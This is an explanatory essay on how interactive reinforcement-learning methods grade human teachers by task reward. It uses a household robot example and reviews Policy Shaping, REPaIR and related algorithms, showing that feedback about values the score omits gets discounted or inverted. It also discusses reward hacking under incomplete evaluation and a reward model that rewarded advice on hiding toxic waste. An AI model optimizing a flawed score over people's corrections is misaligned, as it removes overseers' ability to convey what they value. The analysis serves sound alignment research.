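# The circularity of trusting human feedback according to whether it improves task scores

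## What is score-based trust, and where is the circle?

Score-based trust is a way to decide how much a person's feedback to a learning machine should count. The machine follows the feedback, its software checks whether a score went up, and the person gains or loses influence accordingly. Roboticists use the method to guard against teachers who make mistakes, and developers of language models use related methods on the human judgments they train on. It works well when the score covers everything the people concerned care about, but if the score leaves something out, people whose feedback points to the omission tend to lose influence as a result.

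Suppose a robot carries laundry and dishes around a house, and its makers score it on how quickly it completes each trip. Two people in the house teach it. Ben suggests shorter routes, including one through the dining room that passes close to an old sideboard. Ruth presses a disapproval button whenever the robot scrapes the sideboard. Following Ben makes the robot's trips shorter, while following Ruth makes them longer because the robot keeps farther from the furniture. Software that evaluates their feedback by trip time will rate Ben reliable and Ruth unreliable. After a few weeks, Ruth's button will hardly change what the robot does, even though nobody in the house decided that scratches don't matter.

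Ben and Ruth are both *feedback sources*, meaning anyone or anything that gives judgments, advice or corrections, including sensors and other programs. A source's *weight* is the number that sets how much its feedback counts. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) describes a similar system, which estimates each trainer's reliability as feedback arrives and uses the estimates when combining the trainers' judgments. Feedback with a weight of zero has no effect, while a negative weight reverses the feedback, so Ruth's disapproval would encourage the robot to scrape the sideboard again.

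The measured quantity, here speed, is the *score*, written M. What the household actually wants from the robot, whether or not anyone measures it, is the *target*, V. The part of the target that the score leaves out is the *omitted value*, U. In the simplest model the two parts add up:

V = M + U

Suppose the household values the seconds saved by the short route at 1 point and counts each scrape as a loss of 5. The short route then adds 1 to M and takes 5 from U, so V falls by 4. Ruth's detour reverses this, lowering M by 1 and raising V by 4. Software with access only to M records a point for Ben and a point against Ruth. Real values seldom add up so neatly, but the example shows how a teacher can give people more of what they want and still look harmful because M falls.

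### Terms from machine learning

Most of the systems discussed here use *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error. After the program acts, it receives a number called the *reward*, and it adjusts its behaviour to get higher rewards in future. The formula that produces the reward is the *reward function*. The *policy* is the rule the program has learned for choosing an action in each situation. For the household robot, the reward might be minus one for every second of a trip, and the policy would be the way it has learned to pick routes.

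When nobody can write a suitable formula, developers sometimes collect human comparisons between pairs of outputs and train a *reward model*, a separate program that predicts which output people would prefer. They then use its predictions as the reward. This is the core of the method that Lambert (2025) introduces in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, with a focus on language models. A reward model is unusual because it is a score made from feedback, but during training it works like any other score, and it too can leave things out. Other scores include accuracy (the share of test questions a model gets right) and validation loss (error on data held back from training, where lower is better).

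### Why people collect feedback in the first place

Lambert observes that many objectives are easy for people to judge but hard to write as an exact reward function. For example, almost anyone can say which of two attempts at a backflip is better, though few people could write a formula for scoring them.

Designers may also leave an attribute out of a machine's objective because it is hard to measure, even though they care about it. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a designer who cares about several attributes of the world but can mention only some of them in the objective. Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is simple to measure, engagement quality and diversity take real effort to measure, and community well-being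 is extremely hard to measure at all. The designers put revenue and engagement quality into the objective. Diversity and well-being become what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call "unmentioned attributes", which belong to U in the notation above.

Designers also leave things out because they don't foresee them. In the running example of *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), a designer wants a robot to reach a pot of gold and to prefer dirt paths. She did not anticipate lava, so her reward function gives it an arbitrary value, and the robot drives into it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions with commercial contracts, which routinely omit some contingencies because covering them all would be impossible or too expensive. On this view, a perfect specification is usually out of reach, and designers should plan for a gap between what they wrote and what they want.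 Human feedback is an obvious way to do that, since a person watching the robot can object to a scratch that no formula covers.

People also collect feedback for a different reason, to speed up learning. A robot that earns a reward only when it grasps a cup may take a long time to succeed once, and a teacher who comments on each movement can shorten the search. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, by Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, describes a method for this use, in which trust in a piece of feedback rises when the total reward supports it and falls when it does not. The paper states that the method requires a correct reward function, because with an imperfect teacher and no other information a robot could not tell what behaviour people want. Given that assumption, checking the teacher against the reward is sensible and not circular, because if U is zero, Ruth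 is only slowing the robot down.

A problem arises when a method is motivated by one use of feedback but tests the feedback in a way that suits the other. *M3HF* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is motivated by the difficulty of designing rewards for teams of software agents, which can leave the agents' behaviour "misaligned". People watch the agents work and comment in ordinary language, and their comments become new terms in the reward. But the weights on those terms then change with the agents' performance, and the formal set-up treats the original reward as a known standard that is hard to learn from but not in doubt. That may be harmless for a cooking game with a clear recipe, but as a general answer to badly designed rewards, the method would run into the following problem.

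### The circle

1. The designers want feedback because the score may be wrong.
2. The system trusts feedback only if following it raises the score.
3. So feedback can never show that the score is wrong.

No piece of feedback counts as evidence against the score, whatever effect it has. If acting on a remark raises the score, the machine gives its source more weight, but the remark has only helped the machine do better at what the score already rewarded. If acting on it lowers the score, the machine gives both the remark and its source less weight. Some remarks leave the score unchanged, as Ruth's might if she asked for an equally fast route that misses the rug. The machine may grant that request, but it won't give Ruth more weight the next time she asks for something that adds a few seconds.

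A shopkeeper would make a similar mistake if he suspected his scales were off, asked his customers to tell him if they noticed anything, and then ignored every customer whose own weighing disagreed with the scales. He would be asking the right people but discarding the only answers that could help him. He needs an *independent check*, a way to test a source that relies on neither that source nor the standard in dispute. A certified brass weight would work for the scales, but it is much less obvious what would work for the sideboard.

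The word "never" in the third step depends on the word "only" in the second. If Ben noticed the bare wood, read the robot's logs and asked the makers to change the score, the correction would come from outside the rule. Some methods that combine a score with human feedback also avoid the circle. Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*, start from a reward that may be faulty and use people's comments on the agent's behaviour to reshape it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) presents a method that learns a correction to an imperfect reward, concentrating on cases where the reward and a person rank two stretches of behaviour differently. Both methods treat a disagreement as evidence that the score is wrong, so a mistaken person can spoil a score that was right.

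### Three ways to grade a source

A designer who refused to grade feedback at all would also be making a mistake, because human feedback can be unreliable. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, warn that an assertive tone can affect how many factual errors people notice in a text. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, expect human feedback to become less reliable as AI systems grow more capable. Designers therefore need something to grade people against, and there are three common choices.

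Score-based trust means grading a source by how its feedback affects a score. It requires no other people or prepared questions, which makes it attractive for a robot with one teacher, but it assumes the score is right.

Another approach is to test people on *known-answer questions*, also called gold questions. These are mixed in with the real work, and somebody has fixed their answers beforehand. In the household, this could mean asking Ben and Ruth which of two routes is shorter. Both would probably get it right and keep their weight. This is fairer to Ruth, but it only shows that she can judge distances. To test her on scratches, someone would have to write an answer key for how much a scratch matters, which would settle the dispute before she was asked.

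*Agreement-based trust* sets a source's weight by how far it agrees with the other sources. It needs enough people, but no score or key, and it assumes that most of them are right most of the time. Ruth gets a high weight if everyone in the house minds the scratches, but she looks like a careless annotator if she is the only one who cares about the sideboard. *Some people aren't worth listening to* (2020) uses a similar method when retraining a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) with feedback from its users. A person's trust score is the share of their labels that match the classifier's own. Because the users are supposed to be correcting the classifier, this brings back something very like the original circle, even without a score for performance.

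These approaches can be combined, and there are others. *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Scherf, Turan and Koert, 2022) supplements a reward-based test with signs from the teacher's behavior: whether the advice is consistent over time, how long the teacher hesitates, and how much the teacher's face moves while choosing. These signs may reveal uncertainty, but they are little help in judging whether a confident, consistent person is asking for the right thing.

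### Means and ends

Ruth's complaint and Ben's suggestions differ in kind as well as in their effect on the time. Ben's feedback is about *means*, or how to reach a goal that everyone already accepts. Whether the dining room is the quicker way is a question of fact, and timing a few trips is a good way to answer it. Ruth's feedback is about *ends*, or what the goal should be. She can agree that the dining room is quicker and still object, because she wants more than speed, and timing trips can't settle what the goal should be.

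In practice, advice on how to reach a goal is hard to tell apart from a statement of what someone values, because the same words or the same choice can express either. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant watches. If she likes the taste of vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often, but if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, a healthier ice cream would please her more. Marklund and colleagues worry about a learner that mistakes a means for an end and pursues vegetables for their own sake. Score-based trust makes the reverse mistake. It treats every remark as advice on how to raise the score, so it counts a statement of what someone values as bad advice.

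One remedy, proposed in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026), is to list a task's objectives and ask why each one matters, until the answers reach objectives that people hold for their own sake. For a car journey, "avoid tolls" leads back to keeping the cost down, and "drive smoothly" leads back to sparing the passengers discomfort. If Ruth says the robot should stay clear of the sideboard because collisions waste time, then completion time is a fair measure of her advice, but not if her reason is that the sideboard was her grandmother's. This questioning doesn't remove the need for a score. Discomfort has no direct measure, so Shi and Knox use a satisfaction rating instead, which can miss some of the discomfort.

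A system that does not ask has only the pattern of approval and disapproval. One source of bad feedback that Kessler Faulkner and colleagues mention is a human teacher who "gets confused about what the goal of the task is". If the reward function is correct, this teacher is wrong, and discounting the feedback helps the robot. But a teacher who has misunderstood the goal and one who thinks the goal is incomplete can give the same feedback, disapproving of actions that raise the score and approving of actions that lower it. A rule based only on the score cannot distinguish them, so it will give Ruth the same weight as someone who thought the robot was supposed to be slow.

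## How do learning agents grade their human teachers by reward?

Designers who use a person's comments to speed up a robot's learning must decide how much weight to give each comment. They can set the weight by hand or have software calculate it from the reward. Software that calculates the weight this way can end up treating Ruth's objections as approval.

### Policy Shaping

Many of these methods build on *Policy Shaping* (2013), by Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, which introduced an algorithm called Advise. A person may label each action the agent takes "right" or "wrong". Earlier researchers had mostly converted such labels into extra reward, but it is unclear how much reward a "right" should earn. Advise instead treats the label as a comment on the policy, indicating whether the person thinks the action was the best one in that situation.

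The algorithm needs one number for the teacher, the *consistency* C. This is the probability that a label agrees with the optimal policy, meaning the policy that earns the most reward. A teacher with C = 1 is always right, one with C = 0.5 might as well toss a coin, and one with C = 0 always says the opposite of the truth. Let Δ be the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" labels for one action in one *state* (the situation the agent is in). The probability that the action is good is then:

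P(good) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

If C is 0.8, a single "wrong" label gives Δ = −1 and a probability of 0.2, and three "wrong" labels lower the probability to about 0.015. If C is 0.5, the probability is always 0.5 and the labels have no effect. If C is 0.2, a single "wrong" label gives a probability of 0.8. The formula in Advise reverses feedback whenever C is below 0.5, so no separate step is needed.

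The agent also has a policy of its own, learned from reward. Advise multiplies the two probabilities for each action and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

π(a) ∝ π_R(a) × π_F(a)

Here π_R comes from the reward and π_F from the feedback. Suppose the household robot has learned from reward to go through the dining room 90% of the time and along the hallway 10%. Ruth has labelled the dining-room route "wrong" three times, and nobody has labelled the hallway, so its π_F stays at 0.5. With C = 0.8, the products of π_R and π_F are about 0.014 for the dining room and 0.05 for the hallway, so the robot now takes the dining room on only 22% of trips. With C = 0.2, the same three labels raise that figure to 95%.

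Griffith and colleagues set C in advance and left estimating it to future work. They assumed that the person "knows the right answer" and that errors arise between what the person means and what the agent observes, so C measures noise. For their experiments, they labelled the best action in every state of small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, and a program gave feedback from these labels with a chosen error rate. Where several actions were equally good, they took ten points off all but one so that each state would have a single right answer.

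With frequent and flawless feedback, Advise outperformed three rival methods. In Pac-Man, it scored 0.77 on a scale measuring gains over unaided learning, and the best rival scored 0.58. But its benefit depended on a reasonable value for C. When the simulated teacher was right 80% of the time and the designers set C to 0.55, the agent learned hardly any faster than it would have alone.

Two years later, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tested the method with 26 volunteers in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, fixing C at 0.7. The volunteers taught better than a simulated teacher. On one Pac-Man board, agents averaged 462 points with human feedback, 444 with simulated feedback and 426 with none. The simulated teacher marked all but one way of winning as wrong, while the volunteers accepted several. This is good evidence that ordinary people can help such an agent in a game where the reward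 matches what they want.

### REPaIR: keep, discard or invert

A single C for each teacher is a coarse measure. Someone who does not know how far a robot's arm can bend may give good feedback until the arm nears its limits, and bad feedback after that. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues' method, REPaIR, therefore calculates trust separately for each combination of state, action and feedback. It revises the feedback before another algorithm, such as Policy Shaping, uses it.

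Learning proceeds in *episodes*, each a complete attempt at the task, and the total reward from an episode is its *return*. The filter works as follows:

1. During an episode, the software records each state, action and piece of feedback, and adds up the reward.
2. At the end, it takes each recorded combination and looks up the best return of any episode that contained it. If the new return is higher, it replaces the old one. Call the stored number R_max.
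3. It rescales R_max to a number q between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values stored so far: q = (R_max − lowest) / (highest − lowest).
4. Trust equals q if the teacher approved of the action, and 1 − q if the teacher disapproved.
5. If trust reaches an upper threshold, the filter keeps the feedback. If trust is at or below a lower threshold, the filter inverts it, turning approval into disapproval or the reverse. Anything in between becomes zero.

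The idea is that an action cannot be disastrous if it was part of one of the best episodes so far.

In Ruth's case, the robot loses a point per second, and its slowest trip took 100 seconds and its fastest took 60. On the fastest trip it scraped the sideboard, and Ruth pressed the disapproval button. The best return for that action is −60, which is also the highest return on record, so q = 1. Because Ruth disapproved, trust is 1 − 1 = 0. The lower threshold in the published experiments is either 0 or 0.05, so the filter inverts her feedback in every version, and the learning algorithm treats her disapproval as approval of scraping the sideboard.

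Now suppose Ruth approves when the robot turns into the hallway, and the best trip by that route took 80 seconds. Here q and trust are both 0.5. The filter keeps her approval because trust is above 0.35, the upper threshold that Kessler Faulkner and colleagues chose for Policy Shaping. The learner would then receive feedback in which Ruth likes both routes equally.

Even a request that wouldn't lower the task score can fail this test, because every action in an episode shares the same return. Suppose the 60-second trip also crossed a rug, and Ruth would like the robot to take an equally fast path around it. Her disapproval of crossing the rug still gets a trust of 0, and the filter would invert it.

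Inversion makes more sense for the errors that REPaIR was built to correct. A source that is consistently wrong is as informative as one that is consistently right, provided the learner knows to invert its feedback. REPaIR uses the reward to decide when to invert, so Kessler Faulkner and colleagues have to assume "a correct reward function". They define correct feedback as feedback that leads to the best policy for the given reward function. By that definition, Ruth's objection is an error, however well she judges what the household wants.

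They defend the assumption by arguing that the method needs only a sparse reward function, with points for reaching the goal and penalties for a few things to avoid, and that people can easily write such functions. That is plausible for a task like grasping a cup, but less plausible for a house, where the list of things to avoid is long and nobody has written most of it down.

### How well REPaIR worked

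The simulated task was to put four objects in one bin and two in another. The agent gained 100 points for ending the task correctly, lost 10 for ending it wrongly, and lost 1 for any other action. A program supplied the feedback, which was correct in a randomly chosen share of states, from none to all. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues added REPaIR to Policy Shaping and to two versions of TAMER, an algorithm that learns to predict a person's feedback. One version, TAMER-P, sometimes takes the action with the best predicted feedback. The other, TAMER-W, adds the predicted feedback to the agent's own estimate of each action's value.

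Each algorithm has a setting for how much to trust the teacher. The researchers kept it at 0.8 with REPaIR and tried ten values without REPaIR. The first number in each table cell is the percentage of those ten values that REPaIR significantly outperformed, and the second is the percentage that significantly outperformed REPaIR. The columns show the share of states with correct feedback.

| Algorithm | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
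|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER-P | 70 / 20 | 70 / 20 | 80 / 0 | 0 / 40 | 0 / 40 | 30 / 50 |
| TAMER-W | 70 / 20 | 70 / 10 | 100 / 0 | 30 / 40 | 30 / 30 | 10 / 60 |
| Policy Shaping | 50 / 40 | 60 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 50 / 30 | 50 / 20 | 60 / 30 |

REPaIR helped most when the feedback was mostly wrong. When the feedback was perfect, it did worse than half of the TAMER-P settings and 60% of the TAMER-W settings, because a learner that trusts a perfect teacher can use all of the teacher's feedback. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues report that REPaIR matched or improved performance at five of the six quality levels for TAMER and at all six for Policy Shaping. That count treats ties as successes and includes TAMER-P at the 60% and 80% quality levels, where REPaIR beat none of the ten settings and lost to four.

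With perfect feedback, REPaIR beat six of the ten Policy Shaping settings. But five of the ten set C below one half, which reversed a perfect teacher's labels, so REPaIR was likely to beat those five. The results do support the researchers' more modest claim that the filter is useful to a designer who has no idea how good a teacher is. A designer who does know can do better by setting the trust by hand.

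In a second experiment, a robot arm learned to grasp a cup. The feedback came from a camera system that tracked whether the gripper was getting closer, although the gripper hid the cup in a quarter of the positions. Policy Shaping with REPaIR earned a total reward of 1788 over 40 episodes, averaged over five runs, compared with 1680 for Policy Shaping with C = 0.8 and 1027 with C = 0.2. The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.44), so the experiment shows that the filter can run on a real robot but not that it improves learning there. The feedback in the two experiments came from a program and a camera system, so neither tested a human teacher who wants something that the reward leaves out.

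### Estimating reliability from the labels

Another way to avoid setting C by hand is to estimate it while the agent learns. *Online Feature Selection for Activity Recognition Using Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Feedback* (Yamagata, Santos-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) presents such an estimator for a wrist-worn device that recognises its wearer's activity. The device had to choose between two calculations, one of which used more power. Its "trainers" were motion sensors and cameras around the house, and its reward combined errors with battery use. Grading these sensors by reward is fair because, although they can be faulty, they have no views about what the device is for.

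*Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* then applied the approach to people. It uses *expectation-maximization*, a technique for estimating two unknowns when knowing either would make the other easy to find. Here the unknowns are whether an action is the best one and how often the trainer is right. The algorithm starts with C = 0.5 and alternates between two steps:

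- Using the current C, the trainer's labels and the agent's own policy, it calculates P₁, the probability that the action is the best one, and P₀, the probability that it is not.
- It then updates the trainer's consistency: C = (P₁ × number of "right" labels + P₀ × number of "wrong" labels) / total number of labels.

The trainer gets credit for labelling an action "right" if it is probably the best one, and for labelling it "wrong" if it probably isn't.

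The algorithm needs the agent's own policy because the labels alone can't show whether Ruth is usually right. Suppose that the robot has only two routes, and that Ruth labels the dining room route "wrong" nine times and "right" once, by accident. The route could be bad and Ruth right 90% of the time, or the route could be good and Ruth right 10% of the time. Both explanations fit her ten labels equally well, so the algorithm chooses between them using the policy that the agent has learned from reward.

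When C starts at 0.5, the labels carry no information, so P₁ equals the agent's existing preference. If the robot initially favours the dining room with probability 0.9, the first update gives C = (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9) / 10 = 0.18. The algorithm now treats Ruth as wrong most of the time, so it counts her nine objections as strong evidence for the dining room. P₁ rises almost to 1, and C settles at 0.1. If the robot had started with a preference of 0.1 for the dining room, the same ten labels would have given C = 0.82 and then 0.9, so the difference in Ruth's rating comes entirely from the robot's initial preference.

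The algorithm averages these estimates over the states the agent visits to give each trainer one overall C. REPaIR would invert Ruth's feedback about the sideboard but judge her other feedback separately. With this algorithm, if her complaints about the sideboard pull her overall C below one half, the robot will also reverse her warning about a wet floor. The paper suggests a future extension that estimates C separately for different groups of states, which would limit this problem without removing it.

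The main experiment used Pac-Man and eight simulated trainers, whose true consistencies ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. Each gave feedback on about a fifth of the agent's actions. The estimates all converged to the true values, and the agent learned faster than it did without feedback or with C fixed at 0.8 for every trainer. In tests with one trainer at a time, a trainer at 0.2 was about as useful as one at 0.8. Usefulness depends on how far a trainer's consistency is from 0.5 because, with only two possible labels, reversing the answers of someone who is wrong four times out of five gives answers that are right four times out of five.

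That result is arithmetically correct, but it leaves open who would score 0.2. A careless person's score drifts towards 0.5, since guesses are right about half the time. Someone who is wrong on 80% of two-way questions must be following some rule that runs against the reward. The paper describes such trainers as adversarial, but they might also have mixed up the buttons or want something different from what the reward measures. The paper does mention that low reliability can indicate a problem with the reward design.

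The experiment could not distinguish these cases. The researchers trained an agent on the same game with the same reward for 10,000 episodes to serve as the simulated teacher, and a program then flipped its answers at random at chosen rates. A trainer's "true" consistency was therefore how often it agreed with a reward-trained agent. The estimator recovered these rates well, but no trainer in the experiment had a reason to disagree with that agent.

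### Trust from reward, agreement and behaviour

Agents were graded on this idea before Policy Shaping. In *Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Interaction with Non-expert Humans in Agent Domains*, Sridharan (2011) had an agent keep several of its best reward-trained policies and compare them with a policy built from a person's feedback. The person's weight is the average degree of match, with better-performing policies counting for more, so trust in the person depends indirectly on reward. Someone who never agrees with these policies gets a weight of zero, and the method ignores their feedback rather than reversing it.

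Sridharan tested this in Tetris and a simulated football game with four people, who knew which performance measures the agent was supposed to maximize. In the football game they deliberately gave wrong feedback about one time in ten, and the agent still did better than it did without feedback. Sridharan also notes that, with enough human feedback, a similar scheme could adjust the weight on the reward by comparing the reward with that feedback. Few of the later methods took up this idea, even though it would let people's judgments serve as evidence against the score.

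In *MTIRL* (multi-trainer interactive reinforcement learning), Guo, Norman and Gerding (2022) base trust in each trainer on agreement with the group. Several trainers say whether an action was good, and the system combines their answers into a verdict, giving more weight to trainers it already trusts. Trainers who agreed with the verdict gain trust and those who disagreed lose it, by an amount that depends on how clear the verdict was. The method assumes that more than half of the trainers do better than chance.

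The verdict then serves as the agent's reward, so there is no separate score for the trainers to contradict. If everyone in the house minds the scratches, the robot will learn to avoid them, which none of the reward-based methods can guarantee. In a simulated grid world with five trainers of 70% average accuracy, the agent got about 90% of the way to the best solution, compared with about 70% for a single trainer. But the simulated trainers differed only in how often they made mistakes, so the test did not cover a trainer who cares about something the others have not noticed.

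Scherf and colleagues combine reward with consistency and behavioural cues. Their algorithm scores each from 0 to 1 and uses the lowest score as its trust in the advice. The reward score follows REPaIR, where advice scores poorly if the best episode that included it had a low return. Because only the lowest score counts, a teacher can't make up for a poor reward score by being consistent and seeming sure, for example by responding promptly every time.

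Their experiments with 28 people are unusual in this literature because some participants had a different idea of the goal. A robot had to sort blue and orange objects into boxes with matching coloured labels. The reward depended on the objects' weight, which only the robot could sense. The participants did not know this rule and tended to advise the robot to sort by colour. As the researchers intended, their advice was useful for picking things up but often wrong about where to put them. The agent learned significantly faster when it used consistency and the reward to decide which advice to trust than when it used a method that only trusted people less over time.

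Response times were little help in detecting this mistake about the rule. When participants weren't told the results, they chose a box slightly faster than they gave other advice, with medians of 1.60 and 1.81 seconds. In a later task, where they knew that weight mattered, they took a median of 2.56 seconds over unfamiliar objects, so hesitation did reveal uncertainty once they had a reason to be uncertain. Facial movements did not clearly separate certain from uncertain advice.

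Sorting by colour was a mistake only because the researchers had made weight the rule. People who wanted the blue things in the blue box could have given the same advice.

### Recent successors

Researchers have since improved the statistics, but the method still depends on the task's reward. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) replaces the single estimate of C with a probability distribution, which makes the method more cautious when a trainer has given little feedback. It also has the agent request feedback on the actions it is least sure about. The agent's reward-trained policy still supplies the prior, and the simulated expert is still an agent trained on the target task.

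Erskine and colleagues ran one of their tests in a simulator of blood sugar control in type 1 diabetes. A virtual adult's blood sugar stayed in the target range 88.6% of the time during training, compared with 60.6% without feedback, and control also improved for a virtual child and a virtual adolescent. A real patient might prefer to run slightly high before a long drive to avoid a dangerous low. If the reward counted only time in range, the estimator would wrongly treat feedback reflecting that preference as unreliable. Erskine and colleagues have not yet tested the method with human feedback, which they name as future work.

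*Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025) takes a different approach, in which an agent receives suggestions while it is uncertain about the state of the world. The agent considers several types of adviser, from one who suggests actions at random to one who nearly always suggests the action with the highest expected reward. It uses each suggestion to update its beliefs about both the world and the adviser. In a game of tag, this raised the average result from −10.7 to −2.8 with a good adviser and to −8.0 with a poor one. Following the poor adviser blindly lowered the average from −10.7 to −13.7.

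This design has an advantage over comparing advice with the agent's current plan, since a surprising suggestion may mean that the adviser has seen something the agent has not. But the model assumes that the adviser and the agent want the same reward. It can represent Ruth as knowing that the hallway is quicker than the robot estimated, or as choosing at random, but not as wanting something else. None of the adviser types in the model is worse than random, so the agent would ignore her advice but at least would not do the opposite.

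Mesto and Cruz (2025), in *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, give five simulated teachers different reward functions, though all five teach the agent to reach the same place. The agent follows whichever teacher has the highest total reward so far. 93% of the time, it chose the teacher with the smallest reward for reaching the goal, which Mesto and Cruz interpret as a preference for caution and consistency. But if a teacher's total grows only while the agent follows it, a teacher that leads early could stay ahead, so the result is weak evidence that grading by reward favours cautious teachers.

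The usual test set-up has also changed little. *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (2026) uses simulated advisers, with accuracies of 100% and 90%, and teacher networks trained on the reward for each task.

### Why feedback changes the speed and not the destination

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues tested Policy Shaping and TAMER because these algorithms do not use feedback to alter the reward or the agent's estimates of future reward. Altering either could change which policy is best. Griffith and colleagues saw this problem when they converted labels into extra reward. When feedback was infrequent or inconsistent, agents could get stuck in loops. Pac-Man, for example, would move back and forth between two squares until the ghost came near. Extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged if it meets a certain mathematical condition, but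 ordinary human feedback can easily violate that condition.

Policy Shaping instead affects which actions the agent tries. The review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes it as guidance that acts on the policy, unlike methods that add to the reward. The agent typically uses *Q-learning*, which estimates the future reward from each action in each state. It updates these estimates from the rewards that follow an action, regardless of why the agent took it. A good teacher leads the agent to rewarding states sooner and a bad one delays it, but with enough exploration the estimates reach the same values with either teacher.

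Cederborg and colleagues compared their teachers by the agents' average scores over the first 1,000 games, not by the final policies, because every agent would eventually learn to win on their boards. Other methods reduce the teacher's influence over time. In the algorithm by Scherf and colleagues, the agent's confidence in its own policy rises steadily, and the agent stops following advice once that confidence reaches its maximum.

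This is a sensible safeguard against a bad teacher, who can delay the robot but not permanently mislead it. It limits Ruth in the same way. She can delay when the robot settles on the route past the sideboard, but can't change its estimate of how good that route is.

She might still change what the robot does, as long as nobody grades her. Policy Shaping multiplies the agent's preference by the teacher's, and with C fixed at 0.8, three objections cut the dining-room trips from 90% to 22%. If she kept objecting faster than the robot grew sure of its route, she could keep it away from the sideboard while its estimates still favoured going past. Estimating C from the reward removes this influence, because each further objection counts as another mistake. Once her C falls below one half, each objection also makes the robot more likely to take the route she is objecting to.

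## When does the score replace what the teachers value?

Grading teachers by reward does not always turn a robot towards the furniture that someone is trying to protect. The argument that it will has three premises:

1. The score leaves out something that people value.
2. The system sets each source's weight from the score alone.
3. Nothing passes from the feedback to the score.

If all three premises are true, feedback about the omitted value loses its influence. The machine then optimizes the score instead of the target, even though its makers collected the feedback to convey the target. Any of the premises can be false, and the consequences depend on which one is.

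### Testing the premises

The first premise fails for some narrow tasks. When Kessler Faulkner and colleagues taught a robot arm to grasp a cup, the reward depended mainly on whether the gripper had something in it, which is nearly all anyone wants from a grasp. In such a task, a low weight on a teacher's advice means the advice is bad, and ignoring it does no harm.

For broader tasks the premise is hard to escape. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, consider work with many kinds of quality and an evaluation that measures only some of them. They prove that an agent with limited effort will neglect the rest. Suppose the designers give quality i a value of w, the evaluation rewards it at rate s, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, is how far the agent follows the evaluation instead of the designers' own aims. The agent then behaves as if quality i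 had this value:

- λs + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation measures it
- (1 − λ)w if the evaluation omits it

If the designers value two qualities equally, with w and s both 1 and λ at 0.5, the agent values the measured quality at 1 and the omitted one at 0.5. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the agent spends 80% of its effort on the measured quality and 20% on the omitted one, whereas the designers would have wanted an even split. Feedback is one way for the designers' aims to reach the agent, so a rule that discounts feedback about omitted qualities would push λ towards 1 and the effort spent on those qualities towards zero. The theorem covers neglect but not direct damage, such as a robot does when it cuts past a sideboard, because in Wang and Huang's model work on one quality harms another only by using up effort.

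The second premise fails if anything besides the score can raise a source's weight. With C fixed at 0.8, Ruth's three objections kept the robot out of the dining room on most trips. But adding a second test doesn't always help. In Scherf and colleagues' method, a poor reward score keeps trust low whatever the results of the other tests.

The third premise fails if disagreement can change the score. In *Targeting Misalignment*, Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025) look for answers on which a language model and a possibly biased reward model strongly disagree. They have people judge those answers, then use the judgments to retrain the reward model. In one of their examples, neither model had training data about environmental damage, and the reward model gave a high reward to advice on dumping toxic waste out of sight. The method improved results on two tasks, but it finds only conflicts between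 the two models, so people aren't asked about anything both models overlook.

Changing the score would also correct Ruth's weight. Once the reward included a penalty for scrapes, her disapproval would coincide with lower returns, and the software would start to rate her as reliable. This works only if her request can change the score regardless of her current weight. *M3HF* does not ensure this, because it weights comments by performance.

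### A model with two teachers

How much influence Ruth loses depends on how the omitted value relates to the score, so the premises alone do not determine it. A small model can illustrate this, though it does not describe any actual system.

As before, V = M + U. Measure M and U as departures from their averages, and scale them so that each has a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. Let r be the correlation between them: 1 if they rise and fall together exactly, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if one always falls as the other rises. Each source i gives reports of this form:

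report = aᵢM + bᵢU + noise

Here aᵢ is how strongly the reports reflect the score, bᵢ is how strongly they reflect the omitted value, and the noise is unrelated to either. The software sets the source's weight to the covariance between the reports and the score, which is positive when the two tend to rise together:

weight = Cov(report, M) = aᵢVar(M) + bᵢCov(U, M) = aᵢ + r bᵢ

The noise drops out because it has no connection with M. Ben reports only on speed, so his a is 1 and his b is 0. Ruth reports only on scratches, so her a is 0 and her b is 1. Ben therefore gets a weight of 1 and Ruth gets a weight of r. Leaving noise aside, the weighted sum of their reports is:

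1 × M + r × U = M + rU

With equal weights, the sum would be M + U, which equals V, so in this model the household would have got exactly what it wanted if nobody had graded the teachers.

Changing the formula would not solve the problem with Ruth's weight. If the software used correlation instead of covariance, noisy sources would get smaller weights, but Ruth's weight would still have the same sign as r. If it used a regression to predict M from both sets of reports, and Ben's had no noise, Ruth's weight would be zero, because Ben's reports would already contain all the information about M.

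The next table shows how closely the weighted sum follows V. A value of 1 means it follows V perfectly, and equal weights give 1 in every row.

| r | Ruth's weight | Correlation with V, score-based weights | Correlation with V, ignoring Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
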